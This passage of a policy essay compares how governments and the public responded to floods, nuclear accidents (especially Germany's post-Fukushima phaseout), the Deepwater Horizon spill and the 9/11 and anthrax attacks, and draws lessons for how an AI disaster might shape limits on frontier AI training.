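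People keep taking precautions after a disaster for longer than they keep reading about it. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases in communities across the United States. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for a home that has flooded. After accounting for geography, which communities flood in a given year is close to random. A change in purchases therefore probably reflects a change in how worried people are. Purchases were 8 percent higher in the year of a flood than in the year before it, and the increase peaked at 9 percent a year later.

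| Measure | Event | How it faded |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia readership (García-Gavilanes and colleagues) | Aircraft crashes | Steep first decline lasted 3 to 10 days |
| Hashtags (*Hurricanes and hashtags*) | Hurricanes | Typically halved about every 5 days |
| *New York Times* articles (Kahn) | Environmental disasters | Near zero after 3 years |
| Mentions in congressional hearings (Kahn) | Three Mile Island | From 52 in the 1979–80 Congress to 3 in the 1987–88 Congress |
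| Flood insurance (Gallagher) | Large floods | No detectable effect after 9 years |

People who only saw a flood on television also bought more flood insurance. In unflooded communities in the same television market, purchases rose a third as much as in flooded ones, and the effect lasted six years. The increase was just as large in communities whose flood history had little in common with that of the flooded town. An AI disaster abroad might similarly make Americans more cautious, though less so than one at home.

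Gallagher could not fully separate two explanations for the decline: residents may forget the flood, or newcomers who never saw it may replace those who did. Homeowners have to renew their insurance every year, so coverage falls soon after concern does. Gallagher notes that automatic renewal would probably keep more of them insured. Most laws stay in force unless they are repealed, but an agency's budget usually needs fresh approval each year, so enforcement of an AI law would probably weaken before the law itself did.

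### Whether repetition weakens the response

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that disasters have lost some of their power to hold public attention. It attributes this to the flood of information, misinformation and political conflict that came with COVID-19. It compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Search interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. But with only six storms in each period, a few that did less damage or struck less populated coasts could account for much of the drop.

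Other evidence suggests that repeated disasters don't always dull the response. Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Gallagher found that insurance rose and fell after later floods just as it had after earlier ones. These results concern news coverage and private precautions, though, and Chen and Kappelman found no change in legislators' votes while mass shootings were becoming more frequent and deadlier. For AI, numbing seems most likely after a run of minor incidents, which could lead people to conclude that AI failures are survivable.

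### A disaster without a precedent

Floods and shootings are familiar, so a new one gives people little new information about the risk. If a town has had five floods in 50 years, a sixth the next year should raise residents' estimate of the yearly risk only from 10 percent to about 12 percent. An AI catastrophe could change estimates more. If someone thinks the yearly chance of one is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent, a single catastrophe should raise their overall estimate from 5.5 percent to about 9.2 percent. After ten years without another, the estimate should still be above 8 percent.

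On these invented numbers, a first AI catastrophe would justify a larger and more lasting change of mind than another flood would. But the calculation assumes that the underlying risk stays the same. AI models change every few months, so evidence from one disaster would go out of date much faster than a town's flood record.

The average reaction to familiar disasters would be an unreliable guide to the reaction to an AI disaster, even if the two were more alike, because reactions vary so widely. Kahn's estimates of the change in environmental voting ranged from a gain of 15 percentage points after Love Canal to a loss of 27 after Chernobyl.

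## Nuclear accidents and national decisions on nuclear power

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany permanently closed eight reactors within five months, while the United States approved two new ones within a year. Both governments were responding to the same accident, which harmed neither country directly, so most of the difference in their responses must come from their own politics.

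### The German phaseout

Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades before Fukushima. According to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021), 28,000 protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, in 1975 and stopped its construction. About 200,000 people demonstrated in Hannover and Bonn after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the Green Party grew out of the movement a year later. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country in 1986. Germany's last new commercial reactor opened in 1989.

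The Greens entered Germany's federal government in 1998 as partners of the Social Democrats. In 2000 the government and the electricity companies agreed on a phaseout, which became law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and required each existing one to close after generating a set amount of electricity, equivalent to about 32 years of operation. Under this plan, the last reactor would close in about 2022. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, then in opposition, called the deal a "destruction of national property" and promised to revoke it.

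They partly did so in 2010, after returning to power. Merkel's government extended the operating lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14 years. World Nuclear News' *A guide* recounts that in return, the companies agreed to pay new taxes and subsidize renewable energy. The extensions moved the last closure into the 2030s, and some 40,000 people protested in Berlin.

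Fukushima led Germany to reverse the policy within days. On March 14 and 15 Merkel suspended the extension for three months and took the seven oldest reactors offline (an eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service). *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) reports that an estimated 250,000 people joined protests in the following days and weeks. On March 27 the Christian Democrats lost the state election in Baden-Württemberg, where they had governed for 58 years, and the Greens went on to provide their first state premier in Germany.

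Merkel also appointed an Ethics Commission that included scientists, politicians and church leaders. At the end of May it recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. The government's technical advisers had reported two weeks earlier that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. The commission instead considered whether society should accept the remaining risk when it had other ways to make electricity.

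In June more than 80 percent of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted to close the eight idle reactors permanently and the other nine in stages by 2022. The Left Party objected only because it wanted a faster exit and a ban in the constitution. The law took effect in August.

A severe energy crisis in 2022 delayed the phaseout by three and a half months but did not stop it. Russia cut gas supplies to Europe that year, when three reactors were still running, and the governing parties disagreed over what to do with them. DW's *Germany and nuclear power* reports that the Free Democrats wanted to keep them open well into 2024, while a Green minister reluctantly agreed to hold two in reserve until April 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by letting all three run until April 15, 2023, when they closed.

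### Whether Fukushima caused it

Clean Energy Wire's *The history of the Energiewende* describes Germany's nuclear phaseout as a return to earlier plans, although most people outside Germany regard it as a reaction to Fukushima. The dates support the source's description, since the laws of 2002 and 2011 both pointed to a last closure in about 2022. Seven of the eight reactors closed immediately after the accident were almost due to close anyway, because they dated from before about 1980 and would have reached 32 years of operation by about 2012. The accident therefore brought closures forward very little compared with the 2002 law, but it brought the last closure forward by about 14 years compared with the 2010 law.

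The answer therefore depends on how long the extension would have lasted without an accident. The extension was less than six months old, and the Social Democrats and Greens both opposed it. Merkel needed the Social Democrats to form a government after the 2013 election, and they would probably have demanded at least a partial reversal. But only Fukushima explains why a government that had just fought for the extension dropped it in four days.

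The accident's most important effect was probably on the centre-right. A change of government had just undone the phaseout, but after the accident no large party wanted to undo it again. An AI disaster could similarly win over parties that had blocked a limit on AI that other parties already supported. It would be much less likely to create a limit that had no existing support, and no country has had 30 years of mass protest against training AI models, as there had been against nuclear power.

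### A costly policy that became hard to undo

The closures were expensive, though few voters could see the cost. Jarvis and colleagues used hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Coal output stayed roughly level between 2010 and 2017, which implies it would have fallen without the closures.

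Jarvis and colleagues' 2020 working paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of this came from deaths due to air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. The version they published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, again mostly from air pollution. They concluded that the phaseout would seem worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident was. Their method takes the growth of wind and solar power as given, so if the phaseout encouraged Germany to build more of both, the true cost is lower.

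In a 2015 survey that the working paper cites, more than 81 percent of German residents still supported the phaseout. Nobody can identify which people died from the extra pollution the closures caused. The closures also raised electricity prices, which increased most electricity producers' profits, so much of the industry had no strong reason to fight for the reactors. AI companies would fight a halt to frontier work, but the harm to everyone else, such as delayed medical advances, might be as hard to see as the pollution deaths.

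By 2026 some German leaders had turned against the nuclear phaseout but had not reversed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission and a minister in Merkel's government in 2011, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a mistake. Energy Connects' *EU Made 'Mistake' in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed but said, "The decision is irreversible." The environment minister, a Social Democrat, did not accept that the retreat was a mistake.

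Some engineers dispute that the closures are "irreversible". In June 2026 a group of former plant managers told the government that restarts were technically feasible. They relied on a report, written with a pro-nuclear group, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could return to service. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), restarts would require a new law and an early stop to dismantling, and the managers conceded that the plants' operators had no interest in restarting them under current rules.

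Germany's nuclear phaseout now needs hardly any political support to last, because the reactors are being dismantled. A limit on AI training would need support for as long as it lasted, since AI companies would keep their chips and could resume training soon after a repeal.

### The same accident in other countries

Germany's response was unusual. Other governments stopped only new projects, some ordered safety reviews but kept using nuclear power, and several that imposed restrictions have since loosened them.

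| Country | Response to Fukushima | How long it lasted | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Closed 8 of 17 reactors at once and the rest by 2023 | Permanent so far | No reactors; chancellor rules out a return |
| Japan | Took all reactors offline pending new safety checks | Steady restarts only from 2015 | 15 reactors restarted; government wants maximum use |
| Italy | Voters rejected a plan for new reactors in June 2011 | About 14 years | No reactors; cabinet backed a draft law to allow them in 2025 |
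| Switzerland | Decided against new reactors but kept old ones running | 15 years so far | Parliament voted to lift the ban; popular vote due in February 2027 |
| China | Paused approvals of new reactors | About 19 months | Started building nine reactors in 2025 |
| France | Safety review, then a 2015 law to shrink nuclear's share | Government dropped the deadline after two years | Plans new reactors |
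| Britain | Safety review | No halt | Building new reactors |
| United States | Safety review and new equipment rules | No halt | Government wants a large expansion |

Japan's halt to nuclear power has been longer and deeper than almost any other, although the country never passed a phaseout law. The government decided in 2014 to restart reactors that passed a safety check. By October 2026, only 15 of the 54 that existed before the accident had restarted, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). One of them, the sixth reactor at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, restarted in January 2026 after almost 14 years. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports that the plant's seventh reactor will not restart for more than another year because a required counter-terrorism facility is behind schedule.

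Each restart needs the approval of a regulator that Japan created after the accident and, in practice, the consent of the local governor. Courts have also ordered reactors offline. The regulator, the governor or a court can therefore hold up a plant that the national government wants to run. New scandals add to the delay. In September 2026, the company that owns the Hamaoka plant withdrew its restart application after regulators found that it had falsified earthquake data.

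A rule that lets AI companies resume training only when several independent bodies agree might likewise last longer than a moratorium with a fixed end date. The companies would need every body's approval to resume, whereas supporters of a moratorium would have to win a new vote each time it expired. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor needs a host community and a training run may not.

Switzerland and China both restricted future reactors more than existing ones. The Swiss government decided in 2011 not to replace its reactors, and voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017, but existing reactors could keep running as long as they were safe. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that in June 2026 parliament backed lifting the ban. Opponents then forced a popular vote by collecting more than 131,800 signatures, according to Le News' *Swiss parties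 submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). China stopped approving new projects a few days after Fukushima but let companies finish the reactors they were already building.

Existing reactors supply electricity and employ people, so closing them is politically harder than cancelling planned ones. Similarly, governments might leave current AI models on sale after a disaster and restrict the next generation, which nobody uses yet. That would affect frontier work more than most people forecasting a backlash expect. But Switzerland would not have needed the reactors it gave up for many years, whereas AI companies expect their next models to bring in revenue within months, so they would resist restrictions.

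An earlier phaseout law does not guarantee that a country will follow Germany in closing all its reactors. Belgium passed one in 2003 and kept it after Fukushima, but later extended the lives of some reactors and repealed the law in 2025. Sweden decided after a 1980 referendum to close all its reactors by 2010, yet six still produce around 30 percent of its electricity, according to DW. Germany's 2002 law set a deadline about 20 years away, and its last reactors closed only a few months after that deadline. The Greens were in government when it arrived, which may have helped.

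These decisions slowed the world's nuclear industry only briefly. Output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012, then grew to a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, about a sixth of it from China, according to bne IntelliNews. Most of China's growth was not displacement as defined in the earlier formula, because Chinese reactors do not supply countries such as Germany and China would have built them anyway. An AI model can serve customers almost anywhere, so foreign rivals would have more to gain from a national halt to AI work than from a national halt to nuclear power.

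The industry's decline also began well before Fukushima. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996, 15 years before the accident, and is now 9 percent, RenewEconomy reports. Someone who compared only 2010 with 2025 would therefore blame Fukushima for a decline that was already under way.

### How far opinion moved

Policy changed much more abruptly than public opinion did in most countries. A Gallup International poll in 47 countries asked people for their current view of nuclear power and their view before the accident, which had happened shortly before the poll. Support fell from 57 to 49 percent overall, and from 62 to 39 percent in Japan. People had to recall their earlier views, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

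A panel study avoids this problem by questioning the same people twice. Visschers and Siegrist (2013) had surveyed Swiss residents five months before Fukushima and questioned 790 of them again directly after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust both fell, but people's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterward. The accident lowered overall support but changed little about who supported nuclear power and why.

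Using long-running household surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, Goebel and colleagues (2015) found that concern about the environment rose significantly in Germany after Fukushima. It then eased, which they attribute partly to the government closing the oldest reactors and announcing the phaseout. A quick and visible response can thus reduce the demand for further action. If a government took one AI product off the market the week after a disaster, it might satisfy many voters who would otherwise have pressed for limits on training.

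Public support for nuclear power took about a decade to recover. In Japan, *Asahi Shimbun* polls after the accident did not find a majority for restarting reactors until early 2023. In Germany, a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, the month the last reactors closed, found that 59 percent thought the exit was wrong. The energy crisis had just pushed up prices in both countries, which may have changed opinion more than the passage of time did.

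### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The decline of nuclear power in the United States started before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, although many people believe the accident ended the industry's growth. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. They had also cancelled around 40 planned reactors before the accident. Many more cancellations followed in the early 1980s, and regulators approved no new reactor until 2012, but companies completed about 50 reactors already in progress. The accident probably deepened the slump by adding costs and delays, but nobody can say how many of the later cancellations it caused.

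About 140,000 people fled the area around Three Mile Island in 1979, although the reactor released very little radiation. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident. The accident's clearer effects were on how companies ran their plants. President Carter's commission of inquiry led to reforms in operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment to suit its users. By December 1979 the industry had founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which compares plants with one another and puts pressure on the weak ones. The newsletter The Option Space recounts that the accident led mainly to voluntary measures abroad, such as safety reviews that a country could request from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

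Chernobyl had larger effects abroad than at home. Its fallout crossed borders, and governments and nuclear operators expanded cooperation on safety beyond the two conventions mentioned earlier. The operators founded a global association modelled on the American institute. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. The Soviet government, which had tried to conceal the accident, put the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl back into service. The last one ran until December 2000. Ukraine's parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later, when the country was short of electricity.

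Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international action plan. The main conventions already existed by then, and far less of the harm crossed borders.

The inspection bodies that operators set up after the two earlier accidents are still active and have outlasted the Ukrainian ban and the Swedish and Belgian phaseouts. Companies tolerate them because a bad accident at one plant threatens all the others, and inspectors do not stop anyone from building. AI companies would have similar reasons to accept shared inspections after a disaster, and to offer them in place of a limit on training.

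## Deepwater Horizon and the offshore drilling moratorium

After Three Mile Island, the House of Representatives rejected a six-month moratorium on new reactors. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Obama administration imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling without asking Congress. Companies could not drill new wells, but existing wells kept producing oil, so the moratorium is a fairly close parallel to a ban on training new AI models that leaves current models on sale.

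The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig drilling BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers and injuring 17. The rig burned for 36 hours and sank. Oil then flowed from the seabed for 87 days, according to an investigation quoted in *From Moratorium to 10 Rigs*, BP's account of its return to the Gulf of Mexico. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) puts the total at nearly 5 million barrels, the largest offshore spill in American history.

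### The moratorium and the court case

President Obama froze new offshore leases ten days after the explosion. On May 28 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended drilling in more than 500 feet of water for six months. Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge blocked the order. Jenner & Block's *Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Deepwater Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2010) explains that the government had not shown how its evidence justified stopping every deepwater rig. The judge called the moratorium "blanket, generic" and "punitive". On July 8 an appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, as ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010) records, and four days later Salazar issued a new one.

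AI companies would probably sue as well. If a government halted training at every laboratory because one company's model had done damage, a judge could raise the same objection. But the drillers gained little from winning, because Salazar had almost immediately promised a replacement order. Companies had little reason to restart an expensive well they might soon have to abandon.

Salazar lifted the second moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early. The head of the offshore regulator said the risks had fallen enough for drilling to resume under existing and new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010). PBS's *Ban Lifted on Deep Water Oil Drilling* (2010) adds that business leaders had pressed for an early end because of the economic cost.

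Some people hurt by the spill also worried about losing the oil industry. "When you took oil away, you pretty much took all the jobs away," a Louisiana shrimper said in a report carried by Petroleum News.

### How long drilling stayed down

Lifting the moratorium did not restart drilling, because each well still needed a permit under stricter rules. Regulators issued the first new deepwater permit on February 28, 2011 (Dittrick, 2012, *US deepwater permits nearing issuance pace before Macondo oil spill*). The halt in permits lasted about nine months, twice as long as the official moratorium.

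Critics called the extra months a "permitorium". A staff report for the House Oversight Committee (2012) said that permits had usually taken two weeks before the spill, and that the regulator issued no new deepwater permits until a judge ordered it to act on five applications. The regulator's *Status of Gulf of Mexico Well Permits* (2012) suggests that permits were delayed because companies now had to prove they could contain a blowout on the seabed, and none managed it until mid-February 2011. The judge issued the order that same month, so the timing doesn't show whether the order or the companies' proof of containment did more to restart permits.

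Drilling slowed even in shallow water, which the moratorium exempted. From the blowout to mid-October 2010, the government issued only 12 permits for new wells there. Killalea attributes the slow permitting to new rules and an apparent shortage of inspectors. A small AI agency that suddenly had to approve training runs might likewise delay projects that lawmakers never meant to stop.

Drilling recovered well before oil production did. The Louisiana Department of Natural Resources counted the rigs working in federal waters off the state's coast, and the regulator's *Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Production* (2016) gives yearly output for the whole Gulf.

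| Measure | Before the blowout | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deepwater permits (Dittrick) | 67 in the year to February 2010 | None for about nine months | 61 in the year to February 2012 |
| Rigs off Louisiana (Louisiana Department of Natural Resources) | At least 40 | 11 soon after the moratorium began | 39 in January 2012 |
| Gulf oil output (*Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Production*) | 570 million barrels in 2009 | 459 million in 2013 | 553 million in 2015 |

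Deepwater drilling returned to its pre-spill level in 2012, according to the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie (UPI, 2013). Oil output was still falling then, because a deepwater well can take years to start producing. Output did not pass its 2009 level until 2016, according to the EIA's *Gulf of Mexico crude oil production, already at annual high* (2017).

From 2010 to 2015, production fell short of the 2009 level by a total of about 386 million barrels, or eight months of production at the 2009 rate. The moratorium may not have caused all of that loss, because several large fields had opened in 2009, making it an unusually good year, and output was already slipping before the accident. But comparing later years with 2009 may also understate the loss. Government forecasters had expected output to rise above 1.8 million barrels a day in late 2010, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Deepwater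 Gulf of Mexico rebounding from Macondo* (2013), but it averaged only 1.3 million in 2011.

Total US oil production still grew by 790,000 barrels a day during 2012, mostly from shale fields on land, which the moratorium did not cover. A cap on the largest AI training runs could similarly push money into methods the cap does not cover.

Some rigs left the Gulf during the drilling halt, but companies had a strong reason to come back because the oil was still there. BP, whose well had caused the spill, was running ten rigs there by 2015. An AI laboratory that moved its researchers and model weights abroad would have less reason to return.

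Cheaper oil later reduced drilling in the Gulf without any order from regulators. The EIA reports that the average number of rigs there fell from 55 in 2014 to 22 in 2016 as prices dropped. Frontier AI work might similarly slow sharply, even without a new law, if a disaster made investors doubt that AI would be profitable.

### The regulator that was divided and reunited

Before the spill, a single agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed, collected the revenue and policed safety. It had a poor reputation. According to AP, the Interior Department's inspector general found in 2008 that employees had accepted gifts from the companies they regulated, and had used drugs and had sex with those companies' staff. The agency's head resigned in May 2010. Over the next year and a half, the department split the agency into a leasing bureau, a safety bureau (the Bureau of Safety and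 Environmental Enforcement, or BSEE) and a revenue office.

This reorganisation lasted almost 15 years, under presidents of both parties. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that recombined the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration, leaving only the revenue office separate. In the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed company failures rather than the old agency's structure, and that the safety rules remain in force.

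Opponents see a return to the old conflict of interest. People who had investigated the old system warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior Democrats asked for an inquiry (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the new agency's acting director announced a move to Halliburton (Patteson 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), the oilfield services company that had supplied the cement for the Macondo well.

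It is too early to tell whether the merger will make drilling less safe. But a reform that rests on an executive order can be fragile. Because Salazar could split the agency without a vote in Congress, Burgum could reverse most of the split the same way. The airline board that Patashnik and Zelizer describe was harder to bring back because Congress had abolished it by law. If a president responded to an AI disaster by creating a safety office by executive order, a successor could close it just as easily.

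### Loosening the drilling rules

The investigations focused partly on the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of a well that is meant to seal it in an emergency. The government issued a first set of safety rules in October 2010, which still govern permits, according to BSEE's *Status of Well Permits in the Gulf of America*. It did not issue the fuller well control rule, which tightened requirements for blowout preventers, well design and monitoring, until April 2016, six years after the explosion.

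The first Trump administration ordered a review of the rule a year later and loosened it in May 2019. By then the regulator had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026).

BSEE has described the 2019 changes differently under different presidents. In 2023, under President Biden, it said the changes had weakened certain safety provisions, and it tightened the rule again, partly by requiring that blowout preventers always be able to seal a well at the highest pressure expected at the surface. In the Federal Register (2026), under President Trump, it stressed that the 2019 revision had left most of the 2016 rule unchanged. Both statements can be true, because a revision can leave most of a rule unchanged and still weaken important provisions.

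The bureau's February 2026 proposal is narrow. It would give companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would reduce paperwork. The bureau expects the whole industry to save about $434,000 over ten years, a trivial sum for offshore drilling. A separate proposal would ease safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic. This is the second attempt by a Trump administration to do so (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

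Supervision has weakened more clearly than the well control rule. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a congressional audit dated November 2026, found that the regulator had done fewer checks on spill preparedness since 2019, partly because it had fewer staff. The regulator met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years. The rules for companies' spill response plans still date from 1997, and a rewrite meant to add the lessons of 2010 had stalled by May 2026.

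### Why Exxon Valdez led to a law

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 within 17 months. The law required new tankers to have double hulls and set deadlines for retiring older single-hulled ones. It also made polluters pay more and opened a federal fund for cleanup and compensation.

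Deepwater Horizon released nearly 20 times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez and killed 11 people, but Congress passed no safety law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The House approved a broad bill on offshore drilling by 209 votes to 193 in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. By the time the official inquiry published *Deep Water*, in January 2011, the moratorium had been over for three months and Republicans had just taken control of the House. In 2012 Congress did pass the RESTORE Act, which sent 80 percent of the civil water-pollution penalties to the Gulf region, though it did little to prevent another spill.

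Visible harm, which is central to Birkland's theory, is unlikely to explain why Congress acted after the Alaskan spill but not after the larger one in the Gulf. Although the Alaskan oil coated a celebrated wilderness and much of the Gulf oil stayed offshore, both spills produced pictures of oiled birds, and in 2010 the public could also watch live video of oil pouring from the seabed.

Whether Congress had legislation ready explains more. By 1989, years of deadlock over oil-spill liability had made the main disputes familiar, including whether states could impose stricter liability than the federal government. Congress had created the cleanup fund in 1986 but had not authorised anyone to spend from it. Legislators needed a reason to settle their differences. In 2010, the energy debate was mostly about climate change and where to allow more drilling. Obama had proposed opening new areas to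 oil companies only three weeks before the explosion. Lawmakers had to assemble a drilling-safety package while the well was still leaking, and they soon disagreed over whether to remove the cap on companies' liability for damages.

Economic dependence also had different effects in the two cases. Alaska relied heavily on oil, but a double-hull rule let the oil keep flowing and spread the cost over many years of shipbuilding. A strict drilling law would have directly threatened work that supported the Gulf coast. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, claimed that slow permitting alone would lead to the loss of more than 175,000 jobs, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Deepwater moratorium ends; groups fear slowdown* (2010). The institute had a stake in the outcome, but senators from oil states, including some Democrats, represented voters who found the threat to jobs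 believable.

The administration's quick action may have reduced the pressure on Congress too. By August 2010, drilling had stopped, the old regulator was being dismantled, and BP had promised $20 billion for claims. A senator could reasonably have thought the urgent problems were already being dealt with.

A testing requirement for AI would resemble the double-hull rule, because companies could keep building and selling models while they complied. A long halt to training would be more like a halt to drilling.

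### Liability and emergency equipment

The Oil Pollution Act, which is still in force, helped to make BP pay after Deepwater Horizon. The law made offshore operators liable for the full cost of cleanup and for up to $75 million in damages. The cap on damages does not protect a grossly negligent company, and BP waived it. In 2016 a court approved a settlement of about $20.8 billion with the federal government and five Gulf states, with instalments running into the early 2030s. BP's shareholders had suffered heavy losses long before the settlement. Regulators have raised the cap for inflation, but Congress has never removed it, so a smaller company that was careless but not grossly negligent could leave much of the damage unpaid.

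The industry also built equipment it had lacked in 2010. Oil companies funded two organisations, Marine Well Containment Company and Helix Well Containment Group, to keep trained teams and capping equipment ready for another blowout. Oil & Gas Journal credits them with helping to persuade regulators that drilling could safely resume. Companies must still show that they are prepared for a blowout before they can get a permit, so they have reason to keep paying for such services. After a disaster, AI companies might similarly agree to pay for a shared emergency team in return for permission to resume training.

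## Aviation security after 9/11 and pathogen controls after the anthrax letters

Unlike the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the attacks of 2001 were deliberate. On September 11, 19 hijackers crashed four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. Within weeks, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The government responded to both attacks mainly by restricting who could get near aircraft and dangerous pathogens. Most of those restrictions are still in force 25 years later, but companies have kept designing new aircraft and scientists have kept studying anthrax.

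### New rules for flying

On the day of the attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every commercial aircraft in the air to land at the nearest available airport (Michigan Public, 2021). It kept flights grounded for at least two days. Airlines lost an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion in sales in the first week (Xu, Holguin-Veras and Bhat). Until that morning, passengers could legally carry knives with blades up to four inches long. The agency immediately banned knives and box cutters and let only ticketed passengers go to the gates (Fortune, 2026).

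President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19, ten weeks after the attacks. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to replace private checkpoint staff with federal ones. It also required reinforced cockpit doors, more air marshals, and explosives screening for all checked bags.

The government largely met these deadlines. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) reports that the TSA had hired 56,000 screeners by the end of 2002, compared with about 16,200 private screeners before the attacks. Airports had previously screened 5 percent of checked bags, and by January 2003 they screened more than 90 percent electronically. All airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors by April 2003, according to Philadelphia International Airport's *A Look at How Airport Security Has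 Evolved Post 9-11*. The TSA also lists matching passengers' names against watch lists among the changes since 2001.

Later plots led to more rules. In December 2001 a passenger tried to light explosives in his shoes, and screeners began asking people to take theirs off. In 2006 British police foiled a plot to blow up ten aircraft with liquid explosives, which prompted the limit on liquids in carry-on bags, according to PBS.

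| Measure | Start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of all flights | September 2001 | Ended within days |
| Only ticketed passengers at gates | September 2001 | Still the general rule, but the TSA is relaxing it |
| Federal screeners | 2002 | In force at most airports |
| Explosives screening of all checked bags | 2002 | In force |
| Hardened cockpit doors | All airlines by April 2003 | In force |
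| Shoe removal | 2001 in practice, 2006 formally | Ended in July 2025 |
| Limit on liquids | 2006 | In force, with a possible exemption for some passengers' water |

The government has mostly relaxed the rules that annoyed passengers and kept the expensive ones. In September 2026 the TSA announced a programme that will let people without tickets accompany or meet relatives at the gate, for the first time since the attacks. 6abc's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026) reports that members of PreCheck, the TSA's scheme for pre-vetted travellers, might soon be able to carry water through security. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reports that the 3.4-ounce limit still applies to other liquids.

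### Who paid for the new security

Blalock and colleagues measured how much the new security discouraged people from flying. Airports began screening checked bags at different times in late 2002, so the researchers compared airports that had started with those that had not. They also looked at connecting passengers, because these passengers took the same flights without going through security again.

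Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6 percent, and by about 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. The number of connecting passengers did not fall, so a local slump in demand probably doesn't explain the drop. On trips under 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving is often a realistic alternative, the drop was about 16 percent. Replacing private checkpoint staff with federal ones had little effect on passenger numbers.

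Blalock and colleagues roughly estimate that baggage screening cost airlines $1.1 billion in revenue in the last three months of 2002 and led to 129 extra road deaths in that period as people drove instead of flying. These totals are probably too high for those months because they apply the full decline in air travel to the whole country, although 33 of the 50 busiest airports began screening bags only after mid-November. The figures better describe three months in which every airport screened bags. The researchers also could not measure how long the decline lasted, because by early 2003 no unscreened airports were left for comparison.

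Airlines' other costs, according to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, included extra fuel to carry the heavier cockpit doors and free seats for air marshals. Passengers, pilots, airports and airlines had to change what they did, while aircraft makers mainly had to fit a stronger door. Boeing launched the 787 in 2004 and Airbus first flew the A380 in 2005.

Boeing abandoned a faster airliner, the Sonic Cruiser, in 2002 because airlines that were short of money wanted cheaper flights more than faster ones, not because any rule forbade the plane. An AI attack could similarly change which models companies build by changing what customers will pay for.

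### Whether the security is worth its cost

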